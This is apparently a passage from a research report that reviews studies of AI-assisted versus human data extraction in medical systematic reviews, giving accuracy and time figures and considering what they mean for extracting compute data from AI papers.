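Few researchers have compared AI-assisted with purely human data extraction from AI papers. Medicine has more evidence because its systematic reviews collect figures from many studies under strict rules. *Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews* recommends that two people extract the data separately or, at a minimum, that one check the other's work. Cochrane, an organisation that produces such reviews, describes independent extraction by two people as mandatory for outcome data in its training slides.

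*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a 2025 pilot in which two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks from clinical trials, half of them with output from an AI model called LEADS. With LEADS, their accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, and their average time per task fell from 114 to 83 seconds. This is encouraging, but 15% of the assisted answers were still wrong. Without LEADS, the researchers got 20% wrong, so one expert's unchecked labels are a weak standard for correcting a trend.

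*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised crossover trial from 2026, tested a tool on papers about emerging infectious diseases. People took an average of 27.5 minutes with the tool and 34.5 minutes without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). The paper reports a saving of 7.9 minutes, although the two averages differ by 7.0 minutes.

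All 9 extractions made with the tool and all 11 made without it were correct. But with only 9 extractions, the true error rate with the tool could still be as high as 30%.

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in parallel groups, with adjudicators who didn't know which group had produced the data. People verified everything the AI model extracted. The researchers used three versions of Claude, which makes it harder to apply the combined result to any one of them. They also warn that classifying errors required subjective judgement and that working time was difficult to record consistently.

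Other studies compared AI output with a human reference:

| Study | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two health reviews with a customised ChatGPT (2025) | 91.5% and 89.3% agreement with human extraction | Under 14 minutes per paper including human review, 22 minutes less than by hand |
| Review of metabolic research (2026) | 92.0% average accuracy over 23 fields | About 3.5 hours, compared with 32 hours for two people |
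| Review for health economics (2026) | 72.9% average accuracy | – |

The averages hide large differences in accuracy between data fields. In the metabolic review (*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*), the AI model made no mistakes on each study's country or on participants' height and weight, but it was right only 57.6% of the time about how long after a coronavirus infection people had joined a study.

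The health economics review, *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, found more wrong answers for costs than for any other type of data. On average, 25.4% of the extracted cost figures were incorrect, and no paper was free of errors. Like compute figures, cost figures depend on units and on what the total includes, so their error rate may be a better guide to extraction from AI papers than the error rate for height or weight.

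The first row comes from *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, which measured ChatGPT's agreement with people, so some of the mismatches may have been human errors.

These results apply only partly to AI papers. Many of the values extracted from medical papers, such as the number of participants, are standard items that researchers expect reviewers to collect, while AI papers often leave out the number of GPUs or the training time. Reviewers usually check a medical value by comparing it with the text, but to check a training compute estimate they also have to judge the assumed utilisation, the number format and whether the total should include an earlier model. The time savings may therefore be smaller for compute data, and a person who starts from a plausible estimate could accept its assumptions without noticing them.
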